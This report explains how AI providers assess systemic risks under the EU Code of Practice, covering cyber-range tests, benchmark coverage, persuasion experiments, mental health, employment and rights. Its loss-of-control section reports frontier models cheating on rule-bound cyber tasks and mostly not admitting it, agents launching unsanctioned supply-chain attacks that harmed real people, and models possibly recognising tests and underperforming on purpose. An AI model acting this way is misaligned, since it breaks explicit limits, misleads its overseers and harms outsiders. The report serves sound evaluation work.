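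Other measurements suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps monitored, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because later steps depend on earlier ones.

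The chat records partly explain why the models did not help more. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often produced incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for cloning. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because video is better than text for learning manual skills.

The trial is good evidence that benchmark scores can overstate what a novice will achieve in a laboratory. It doesn't do much to show that a model released in late 2026 is safe, because newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, and the trial did not cover trained biologists or people working in teams. Providers would also find it hard to repeat such a trial for every release. The laboratory work took about 40 business days, twice the Code's indicative period, and the results appeared six months after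 it ended.

### Cyber offence: a simulated company network

AISI tests whether models can carry out a whole cyberattack in simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, across four subnetworks and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The model starts inside the network without login details. It then has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move through the network, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes.

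In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack on the range The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in six of ten attempts. That version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, and it did so in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, up from the two of ten that Digital Watch had reported earlier. By July another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the best result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

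Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%, so the difference between three and six successes could be due to chance. But even one success shows that the model has the capability, and an attacker who can easily retry needs to succeed only once.

Retrying is harder in a real network, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders. AISI says its ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alerts. The test networks are also small, and the attacker starts with a foothold. A complete run shows that a model can link dozens of steps without help, but not that it could do so unnoticed in a well-defended company.

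The ranges also help show how long a capability remains exclusive to the leading companies. The Decoder reported that on AISI's narrow tasks, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to five months earlier. The gap was wider on the ranges. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5. A provider that justifies a release by pointing to what others already offer therefore needs recent comparisons.

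### Loss of control: breaking the rules of a test

To assess loss-of-control risk, a provider needs to know both what a model can do and whether it tends to disregard instructions. In July 2026 AISI published a study of this tendency. AISI gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cyber tasks with clear rules and counted how often they cheated, which it defines as trying to reach the goal through a shortcut that the rules banned or that was outside the task's scope.

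The UK's AISI tested five frontier models, and all of them tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7 in between. When AISI asked about it afterwards, most of the models did not admit what they had done, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

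With 475 runs per model, the sampling error is about three percentage points either way, so the gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models is unclear. The study shows that these models do not reliably respect explicit limits while pursuing a goal. This is relevant to loss of control, which the Code defines partly as people losing the ability to direct a model reliably. The study does not show that a model would resist being shut down, or how often it would break rules in ordinary office work. Hacking tasks reward looking for loopholes, and the models may have started looking for them in the rules of the task as well.

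Cheating also distorts cyber test results. If a model finds the flag through a banned shortcut, automatic scoring counts it as a success even though the model did not use the skill being tested. Testers may notice this only if they read the record of the run, which is a practical reason for the close inspection that the Code's glossary recommends.

In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models. Such attacks reach a target through software or services it relies on. AISI also disclosed that during one of its own routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it examined why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. Incidents like these show that tests can endanger outsiders.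 Appendix 3.4 requires security measures for evaluations, but links them to the risks of giving testers deeper access to a model, not to harm the model might do during a test.

### How much public benchmarks cover

Providers often report results on public benchmarks, which are standard tests that anyone can run. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities on the Code's list. It used five benchmarks from major developers' published reports and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions written by experts. Together the six contain 194,955 questions.

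The researchers labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand and compared their labels with those of three language models. They then used the model that agreed best with the human labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the full collection. Its agreement, after allowing for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement. They used 13 of the Code's 14 capabilities, leaving out the ability to cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights.

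On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for hallucination and 31.2% for unreliable performance. A question could count towards both. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research. Prandi and colleagues also grouped the labels under the four specified risks. The last column of the table covers only the questions closest to each risk.

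| Specified risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Most directly relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on knowledge of such threats |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 16 on autonomy or self-reasoning |

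The 88.2% for manipulation is misleading. Almost all of it comes from questions on hallucination and social bias, and a wrong answer in a general knowledge exam counts as hallucination, though it doesn't show whether a model could manipulate voters. Similarly, 813 of the 844 questions under loss of control concern misalignment, and most of these test knowledge of ethical theories. The shares may also be too high because the researchers appear to have counted questions with several labels more than once.

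The study is less convincing as evidence about testing in general. It excluded coding benchmarks and confidential evaluations, as well as SecureBio biosecurity tests that its own survey found in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports. More than half of its questions come from MMLU, a general knowledge exam. MMLU's standard test set has only about 14,000 questions, so the 115,700 MMLU questions in the study must include practice material on which companies do not report scores. Specialised tests also existed by then, such as RepliBench, AISI's self-replication benchmark from spring 2025. The study supports the narrower but still important conclusion that a provider cannot satisfy Measure 3.2 with popular general benchmarks alone.

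### Average and worst-case scores

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (September 2026), Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues combined 19 more relevant benchmarks into a Systemic Risk Index. The index sorts 1,188 test items under the four specified risks and scores 18 models from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer responses.

The researchers give a model each item in its original form, then in reworded or reframed versions, and finally in an invented work setting with documents and an earlier conversation. The original version does not count towards the score because the model may have seen it in training. The average score uses all the altered versions. The worst-case score takes the model's lowest result on each item and averages those results across items.

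Suppose two models each face ten harmful requests in two versions, and score 100 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. Model A responds safely to both versions of eight requests and to neither version of the other two. Model B responds safely to both versions of six requests and to only one version of each of the other four. Both give 16 safe responses out of 20, so both average 80. Worst-case scoring counts only the lower score for each request, so Model A still gets 80 but Model B gets 60.

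The 18 models' worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points below their averages. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B both averaged about 72, but their worst-case scores were about 50 and 36. The average better reflects what happens when an ordinary user asks once, but the worst case is more relevant to misuse because someone who wants help with an attack can keep rephrasing the request.

Worst-case scores tend to fall as testers add more versions of an item, even if no version is harder than the others. A model that fails at random 5% of the time will fail on at least one of five versions about 23% of the time. Rewriting an item can also change what it tests. A human checker compared 96 altered items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did.

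The index can also account for a model's capability, because a weak model that answers every harmful request may be less dangerous than a very capable one that occasionally does. The combined score is *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*, where *s* is the safety score, *c* is the model's score on an outside capability index, and *w* is a weight from 0 to 1. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 50 gets 80 when *w* is 0, about 63 when it is 0.5, and 50 when it is 1. The formula does not determine which weight is right.

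Emmerson and colleagues do not present the index as a measure of legal compliance. In their survey of 21 users, 20 reported understanding what the scores meant, but only 10 reported understanding what the scores did not represent. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to stop an average from hiding failures, which is to give a system the lowest safety rating if at least 20% of its actions are unsafe, whatever its other results.

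### Saturated, contaminated and recognisable tests

A test is saturated when models solve nearly all of it. Every leading model had solved AISI's basic cyber tasks by February 2026, according to The Decoder. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored nearly 100%, and that the latest models were beginning to exceed the limits of AISI's cyber test framework. A saturated test still shows that a model has a capability, but not how far the capability extends beyond the test. The provider then needs a harder test, or has to assume that the model could do more than the test measures.

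Contamination occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. Prandi and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that GPT-4's training included data from two mathematics benchmarks. In a safety test, a contaminated model might refuse the exact requests in a public benchmark but comply with similar ones.

Emmerson and colleagues found that rewording the questions in their 19 benchmarks lowered no model's score by more than about three points on average, which suggests that memorised wording is not the main problem. The invented work settings had much larger effects, lowering DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 72 to 52 and raising Claude Haiku 4.5's from 87 to 93. A model could still match a reworded question to one in its training data, so the comparison does not rule out contamination. Raza and colleagues would discard a benchmark's result when contamination reaches 40%, but that threshold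 permits a lot of contamination, and they have not yet tested their framework in practice.

Some models may also recognise when they are being tested, even if every question is new. The Code lists this ability among its possible sources of systemic risk. The result will understate a model's harmful tendencies if it behaves better when it recognises a test, and its abilities if it deliberately performs worse. A larger sample does not correct either error, because the error affects every run.

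In April 2026 AISI reported that an open-source agent it was running in an isolated environment had identified AISI as the organisation running the test, despite AISI's countermeasures. The agent also identified one of the operators and worked out when AISI had carried out some of its research. The experiment shows that test environments can contain many clues, but not that the agent behaved differently because of them.

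When a model may have recognised a test, good results are harder to interpret than bad ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 may have scored higher in the invented work settings because the context made the harm in a request more obvious, or because the settings, which another language model had written, looked artificial. The scores fit both explanations. But when a model breaks explicit rules in a test, the provider knows that the model can do so, whether or not it recognised the test.

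## Assessing harms to democracy, health, the economy and rights

Tests for weapons or cyber risk measure what a model can do in one session, such as breaking into a simulated network. Harms to democracy, health, the economy and fundamental rights rarely appear in such tests, because they usually build up from small effects on many people. A chatbot that makes ten million voters slightly more sympathetic to a policy could change what a country decides, yet a tester who read any one of the conversations would probably find nothing wrong with it.

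The harm also depends on what people and institutions do with the model's output. A biased score keeps an applicant from getting a job only if a recruiter acts on it. Some effects, such as emotional dependence, take months to develop. Other causes act at the same time, so a provider that sees junior hiring fall or loneliness rise can't assume that AI is responsible, let alone its own model.

### Information from outside the model

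Measure 3.1 of the Code requires providers to gather "model-independent information" about each risk they have identified. Samwald and colleagues define this as data and research that do not concern one specific model but can inform the assessment of several. They list eight example methods:

- web searches
- literature reviews
- market analyses, for instance of what rival models can do
- reviews of training data
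- analysis of past incidents and incident databases
- forecasts of general trends
- interviews or panels with experts
- interviews, surveys, consultations and other participatory research with the public, including vulnerable groups

The provider chooses the methods and how far to take them, as long as the effort is proportionate to the risk. For cyber offence, this information mostly supplements the tests. For a harm such as job losses, it may be most of the evidence, because no one can reproduce the labour market in a test environment.

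Under Measure 3.2, the provider must also use the information when designing its own tests. Suppose a survey finds that most people who use chatbots for emotional support return to the same conversation night after night. A test that scores the model's reply to a single message would miss this pattern, so the provider should test conversations that run over many sessions.

Incident databases are useful for finding kinds of harm that nobody at the company thought of, but they are a poor guide to how common a harm is because they mostly contain cases that a journalist, lawyer or researcher noticed. Consultations have a similar limit. Ten interviews with job applicants can show how a biased tool affects people, but not how many applicants it affects.

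### Democracy: from persuasion to votes

Harmful manipulation is the one risk in this group that every signatory must analyse. Researchers usually measure persuasive ability in controlled experiments. Participants state an opinion, talk to a persuader and state their opinion again. The researchers then compare the change with the change among people who discussed a neutral topic.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The researchers registered their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes with either a person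 or a leading AI model, without being told which.

The AI models changed opinions more than any group of human persuaders did, even though the humans had strong incentives. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Opinion change they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
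|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The gap narrowed, but the debaters' improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

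Volume seems to explain much of the AI's lead. The models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to human length and speed, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable factual claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This explanation is less certain than the lead itself, because the 89% figure rests on only 13 averages and the restriction changed length and speed together.

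Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. When more of the claims were false, participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. A model that invents facts may therefore persuade people just as well as one that doesn't, and leave them worse informed.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The experiment measured real behaviour, though the stakes were low.

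The effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people from the first three experiments rate their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect after about four and a half months.

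Persuasion can change an election only if the persuader reaches voters who are willing to talk, the effect lasts until polling day and influences how they vote, and opposing campaigns do not cancel it out.

A rough calculation converts these effects into votes. Suppose ten million people vote in a contest between two candidates, and one campaign gets 500,000 of them to have a single conversation with an AI. Suppose also, generously, that each point of opinion change makes 1% of these 500,000 voters switch sides. With the immediate effect of 12.9 points, 64,500 people switch and the margin between the candidates moves by 1.3 percentage points. With the later effect of 1.9 points, 9,500 people switch and the margin moves by 0.2 percentage points. Either shift could decide a very close election. But the calculation assumes that 500,000 voters would have the conversation without being paid, whereas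 Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants.

Other research gives reasons to expect smaller effects. Hackenburg and colleagues cite 59 earlier experiments in which political advertisements had small effects, and one of their own earlier studies, in which effects on attitudes could be unrelated to effects on behaviour. They did not test vote choice. To measure an effect in a real election, a campaign or research team would have to randomly choose which voters have conversations with an AI, then compare turnout or survey answers afterwards. Counting fake videos or automated accounts during a campaign is easier, but it measures only what voters might have seen, not whether it changed their votes.

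The experiments show that leading models, when instructed to persuade, outperform skilled people in text conversations. This is directly relevant to the Code's definition of harmful manipulation, which mentions multi-turn conversations and people who cannot tell they are being influenced. A provider could repeat the basic experiment on a new model. With about 1,000 conversations per group, as in this study, the margin of error is around 1.5 points, so the experiment would not detect small differences between two models. The experiments don't show how persuasive a model is when nobody has asked it to persuade, or how often people use it for political persuasion, which the provider would have to learn from its own usage data.

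### Mental health: trials, logs and reported cases

For mental health, the relevant outcomes include loneliness, dependence on the chatbot, psychiatric symptoms and the quality of the model's replies to people in crisis. Providers can study these with randomised trials, usage logs and reported cases, which have complementary strengths and weaknesses.

In a randomised trial, researchers might assign some people to use a chatbot every day for several weeks and others to use it rarely or not at all, then compare the two groups' answers to standard questionnaires on loneliness or mood. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups is good evidence that the chatbot caused it. Comparing people who already use chatbots heavily with people who don't gives much weaker evidence, since lonely people may turn to chatbots more often.

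Trials are good at measuring average effects but can easily miss rare ones. If none of the 1,000 people in a trial suffers a severe episode, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. (Under the statistical "rule of three", the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/*n* when there are no cases among *n* people.) Among 100 million users, that rate would mean 300,000 severe episodes. Researchers also can't ethically assign people in crisis to a model that might make them worse, so the people at greatest risk are usually missing from the trial. Even if they take part, an average can hide the harm to them, because a chatbot that slightly comforts nine people and seriously harms a tenth might still improve the group's mean score.

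Usage logs cover far more people. A provider can run a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, over millions of conversations to find signs of psychosis, self-harm or strong attachment. But when these signs are rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10,000 of ten million conversations involve a real crisis. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 9,000 real cases and 99,900 false ones. Only about one flagged conversation in twelve is real, and a provider that published the raw count would overstate the problem roughly elevenfold. Human reviewers can correct the estimate by checking a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations.

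Even a corrected count shows only what people wrote, not what happened to them after they closed the app or whether the chatbot made their condition worse. Privacy is also a constraint, because these conversations are among the most sensitive people have.

Reported cases come from lawsuits, news stories, doctors and families. They can contain details that a questionnaire would miss. A full transcript, for example, may show a model agreeing with a person's delusion for weeks or discouraging them from talking to a relative. But cases alone don't show how common such harm is. If 20 in every 100,000 adults enter hospital with psychosis each year, ten million adult users would include about 2,000 such patients even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have been using it heavily.

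A provider can act on a case before establishing what caused the harm. It can turn the conversation into a test, run it over many simulated sessions and check whether its current model responds the same way. If it does, the provider has found a fault it can fix, whatever a court later decides about the original harm.

Regulators of online platforms already treat mental health as a systemic risk. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the platforms' national regulators, covered risks to mental health and to minors among the key findings of its first report on systemic risks, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*. A chatbot provider could use that report under Measure 3.1, but evidence about social networks does not automatically apply to chatbots, because a social network shows people posts from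 others while a chatbot replies to them privately.

### The economy: what employment data can show

The main question about jobs is whether employment falls in occupations that AI can do, compared with occupations it can't. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examines this with records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with and divides them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

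Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The 19% is a gap in growth, not the share of these young workers who lost their jobs. Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. In July 2025, the gap was 15% on the same measure.

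Economists disagree about whether AI caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reported in June that economists at Google had blamed interest rates. Higher rates make firms cut back on hiring, and technology firms were among those that had expanded most when borrowing was cheap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

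Remote work is a more serious rival to AI as an explanation for the decline in early-career hiring. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Lambert and Schindler use data on 243 million new hires and 407 million online job postings from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They point out that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home. A manager may be reluctant to hire a beginner who needs training if the team is rarely in the office. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* reports that they found the decline to be more closely linked to remote work than to AI adoption.

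The timing supports them, because junior workers' share of new hires began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT launched. The newsletter article *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the share was already about five percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT launched. Fortune reported in May 2026 that it had since fallen to roughly 8 to 11 points below the 2019 level in all four countries. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), published on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, estimates that remote work can explain 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young college graduates.

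That leaves 36%, but causes other than AI could account for some or all of it. The two main studies don't directly contradict each other. Lambert and Schindler look at who gets hired, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues look at how many people hold a job, using ADP data that run further into 2026. An early fall in junior hiring shows that something other than ChatGPT started the decline, but AI could still have made it worse later.

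Brynjolfsson and colleagues have some evidence that AI contributed to the employment gap for young workers. The gap persists when they control for remote work, and it appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks in place of a worker. Where people mostly use AI to assist with their work, employment is flat or rising. Remote work would not obviously produce this pattern. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the US and the UK.

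But Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their study. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the occupations were already diverging before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The sample also overrepresents large firms and, because it follows the same firms throughout, includes only those that survived. The researchers call their results early descriptive indicators, not estimates of a causal effect. AI is probably contributing to the gap, but nobody has yet separated its effect from that of remote work.

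This evidence does not yet establish the effect of any one model. The employment figures reflect every AI tool that firms use. The ranking of occupations comes from ratings made with GPT-4, so the ranking can't show what the most advanced models add. Assessments under the AI Act also cover effects in the EU, but neither study includes an EU country. A provider could look for comparable records from a member state or commission a survey of European employers.

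Providers have their own usage data, which economists lack. Anthropic, for example, publishes an index that matches requests to Claude with occupational tasks and classifies them by whether the model replaces or assists a person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use this index to sort occupations the same way. A provider can use it to decide where to look for effects on jobs, although someone who automates a dull task may keep their job and spend the time on something else.

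Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares in per cent. A monopoly scores 10,000. Suppose ten companies of equal size sell AI tools for accountants, but seven build on one provider's model, two on another's and one on a third's. The market for the tools scores 10 × 10² = 1,000, which looks competitive, but the market for the underlying models scores 70² + 20² + 10² = 5,400. A provider that examined only the tools would miss this concentration.

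Many banks may rely on the same model, which could affect financial stability. A provider can count its customers in finance, but it can't see what those banks owe one another or how they would react in a crisis. Financial supervisors have much of that information, so their assessments are a natural source under Measure 3.1.

### Rights: bias, privacy and sexual images

In a discrimination audit, testers change only the name on a CV, or another sign of ethnicity, sex or age, and compare the results. If the model shortlists 30% of the CVs with one set of names and 27% of those with another, the difference is small, but among a million applicants from the disadvantaged group, 30,000 fewer would reach the shortlist.

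Detecting a difference of that size takes about 3,500 CVs per group, assuming the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect). That would be a large project with human recruiters, but it takes little effort with a model. The testers should use many different CVs, jobs and names, because 3,500 copies of one CV would show only how the model treats that applicant. They should also test in more than one language, because an audit in English provides little evidence of how the model ranks applicants in Lithuania.

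The provider can conclude from such an audit that its model treats otherwise identical applicants differently in this task, but not how many people will miss out on a job as a result. That also depends on the company that builds the hiring tool, which writes its own instructions for the model, and on the recruiter, who may ignore the ranking or trust it completely. Even a model that ranks CVs fairly may give worse career advice to people who write in a dialect.

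Privacy testers often look for memorised training data. They give the model the beginning of a document that contains personal details and check whether it continues with the real text. The provider can do this best because it knows what was in the training data. It can also add invented sequences, such as fake identity numbers, to the data before training. If the trained model reproduces them more readily than similar sequences that weren't in the data, it has memorised them.

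Memorisation is only one threat to privacy. A model may also infer where someone lives from a holiday photograph, or their health condition from the questions they ask, even if neither fact was in its training data. Testing for this requires people who have agreed to let testers check the model's inferences about them. A faulty product might also show one user's conversations to another, which is an ordinary software security problem that no test of the model would find.

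For sexual images made without consent, the basic measurement is how often the model or its safeguards let a harmful request through, including when the user disguises it. A low failure rate may not be enough. If 0.1% of ten million attempts succeed, the model produces 10,000 images, and one image can do lasting harm to the person it shows. The testing itself can also violate people's rights, so testers should use artificial faces or photographs of adults who have consented. Making sexual images of children is generally a crime even in a test, so testers need substitute tasks to assess that risk.

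After release, the provider can count complaints from victims and images removed, and measure how long each removal took. The counts are probably too low, because some victims never find out that an image exists. All these figures also depend on where the model is used, as the Grok case on X showed. If anyone can download the model, the provider may have no usage records.

### Fundamental rights impact assessment

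Audits like these examine one right at a time, usually one already expected to be at risk. A fundamental rights impact assessment instead starts from the people a technology affects and works through the rights it might restrict. The AI Act requires some organisations that deploy high-risk systems to carry out such an assessment. The Code does not require model providers to do so, but the method would suit the broader risks they must consider.

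*Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), by the civil society organisation European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), sets out what an adequate assessment of rights should contain. The company should list every right it has identified as potentially affected and describe how. It should distinguish effects that occurred during the past year from those that might occur in the next, and rate the severity and likelihood of each, with evidence. It should also explain what it learned from outside groups and how it responded.

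The assessment must also cover safeguards, because they can restrict rights too. For example, a filter that stops an image model from producing nudity protects the privacy and dignity of people who might appear in fake images, but it may also block medical illustrations, sex education or art. The provider could measure this by running legitimate requests through the filter, since measuring only how often it refuses harmful requests would favour the strictest filter. The provider could also ask doctors, teachers and victims' groups which mistakes would do the most harm.

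This approach covers more than an audit does, but it relies heavily on judgement. Two assessors could disagree about whether a small restriction on many people's expression is worse than a severe violation of a few people's privacy. The provider has to explain its choice, so a regulator or an affected group can challenge its reasoning.

### What the platforms' assessments were like

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks they pose to society. According to Euronext, these include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on minors, users' physical and mental wellbeing, fundamental rights, elections and public security. These risks overlap considerably with those in the Code, and some of the companies are the same. Google, for example, signed the Code and also files a DSA assessment for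 YouTube.

ECNL reviewed three rounds of assessments, from 2023 to 2025, for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Each report runs to more than 100 pages. The later reports were better organised, and four of the five platforms now include a separate section on fundamental rights, but ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in the content.

The most basic gap was that the platforms did not fully explain their risk ratings. TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "Medium" without showing how it had judged severity or likelihood, or which rights were most at risk. X described a three-tier system but did not disclose its criteria for assigning risks to tiers. YouTube said it had checked its risks against every article of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights but did not publish the details. No platform covered the full range of rights in the Charter, and none meaningfully assessed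 how its own data collection affects privacy.

The numbers that platforms did give often failed to support their claims. X reported that users had appealed against about 2% of its "restricted reach" labels and that 1% of those appeals had succeeded, and concluded that the labels were about 99% accurate. At those rates, 10,000 labels would lead to 200 appeals and two reversals. The 99% figure does not measure the accuracy of the other 9,800 labels, whose targets may not have noticed them or thought an appeal worthwhile.

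ECNL's use of appeals data also needs some care. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed just over half of the decisions that users complained about (247,357 of 483,750). TikTok restored about 43% of the content that users complained about, while reporting that its automated moderation was more than 98% accurate. ECNL is right that the platforms should have discussed these error rates, but the two TikTok figures can both be true. People are more likely to appeal when a decision is wrong, so errors are more common among appeals than among all decisions. Having independent reviewers check a random sample of all decisions would give a much better estimate of the error rate than either figure. AI providers could use the same method to estimate how often their safeguards fail.

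Consultation was also weak. X listed mostly governments and law enforcement authorities as its outside contacts. TikTok mentioned attending RightsCon, a conference on digital rights, but did not explain what it had learned there. A provider that cites a consultation under Measure 3.1 could easily make the same omission unless it records what people told it and what it changed as a result.

Other reviews reached similar conclusions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* found that the first assessments and audits gave too little attention to the platforms' own design and were vague about data and methods. A joint review by the European Partnership for Democracy and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe examined how a later set of assessments dealt with elections and public debate. It covered seven services, including Google Search and, for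 the first time, LinkedIn. The review found "no meaningful evolution" and reported that the platforms still blamed outside actors for most of the danger.

Most of these reviewers advocate stronger assessments, and they could judge only what the companies published, so the platforms may have done better work internally. Still, the reviews agree on a fault that AI providers have an incentive to repeat. Companies are more comfortable describing misuse by outsiders than asking whether their own product design, such as a chatbot that flatters users to keep them talking, contributes to the harm.

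Regulators' summaries can also rely on what platforms say about themselves. The European Board for Digital Services drew partly on the platforms' own reports for its first overview of systemic risks. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the Board needs to examine those reports critically and make more use of research by academics and civil society.

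On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, it has 159 million monthly users in the EU, well above the 45 million threshold. OpenAI will therefore have to assess the risks of ChatGPT as a service under the DSA, as well as those of its most advanced models under the AI Act.

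It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the DSA assessment must cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the figure of 159 million counts only users of ChatGPT's search function, and many conversations involve no search. They think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to include. Otherwise, the assessment could leave out many of the private conversations most relevant to mental health. The search function alone raises questions that a model test would miss, such as whether ChatGPT's choice of sources takes readers away from news publishers. OpenAI will also have to assess its new advertising system.

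The designation also gives vetted researchers a right, absent from the Code, to request data from OpenAI under Article 40 of the DSA. They can request it to study systemic risks and check whether OpenAI's safeguards work, so they could investigate effects on elections or wellbeing without relying on the company's own account. The obligations begin to apply in January 2027.

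## Estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be

To estimate risk, a provider has to connect what a model can do with how often people would suffer harm and how badly. Test results alone are not enough. If a model completes a simulated network attack in six of ten attempts, the provider still doesn't know how many criminals would use it for a real attack, how often they would succeed or how much damage they would do.

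Measure 2.2 of the Code requires the provider to write risk scenarios for each risk it has identified. A scenario must be more specific than "cyberattacks", for example "a criminal group uses the model to lock a regional hospital's records and demand a ransom". It helps to specify who acts, against whom and how, because all three affect the estimate. The Code lets the provider choose an appropriate number of scenarios and level of detail.

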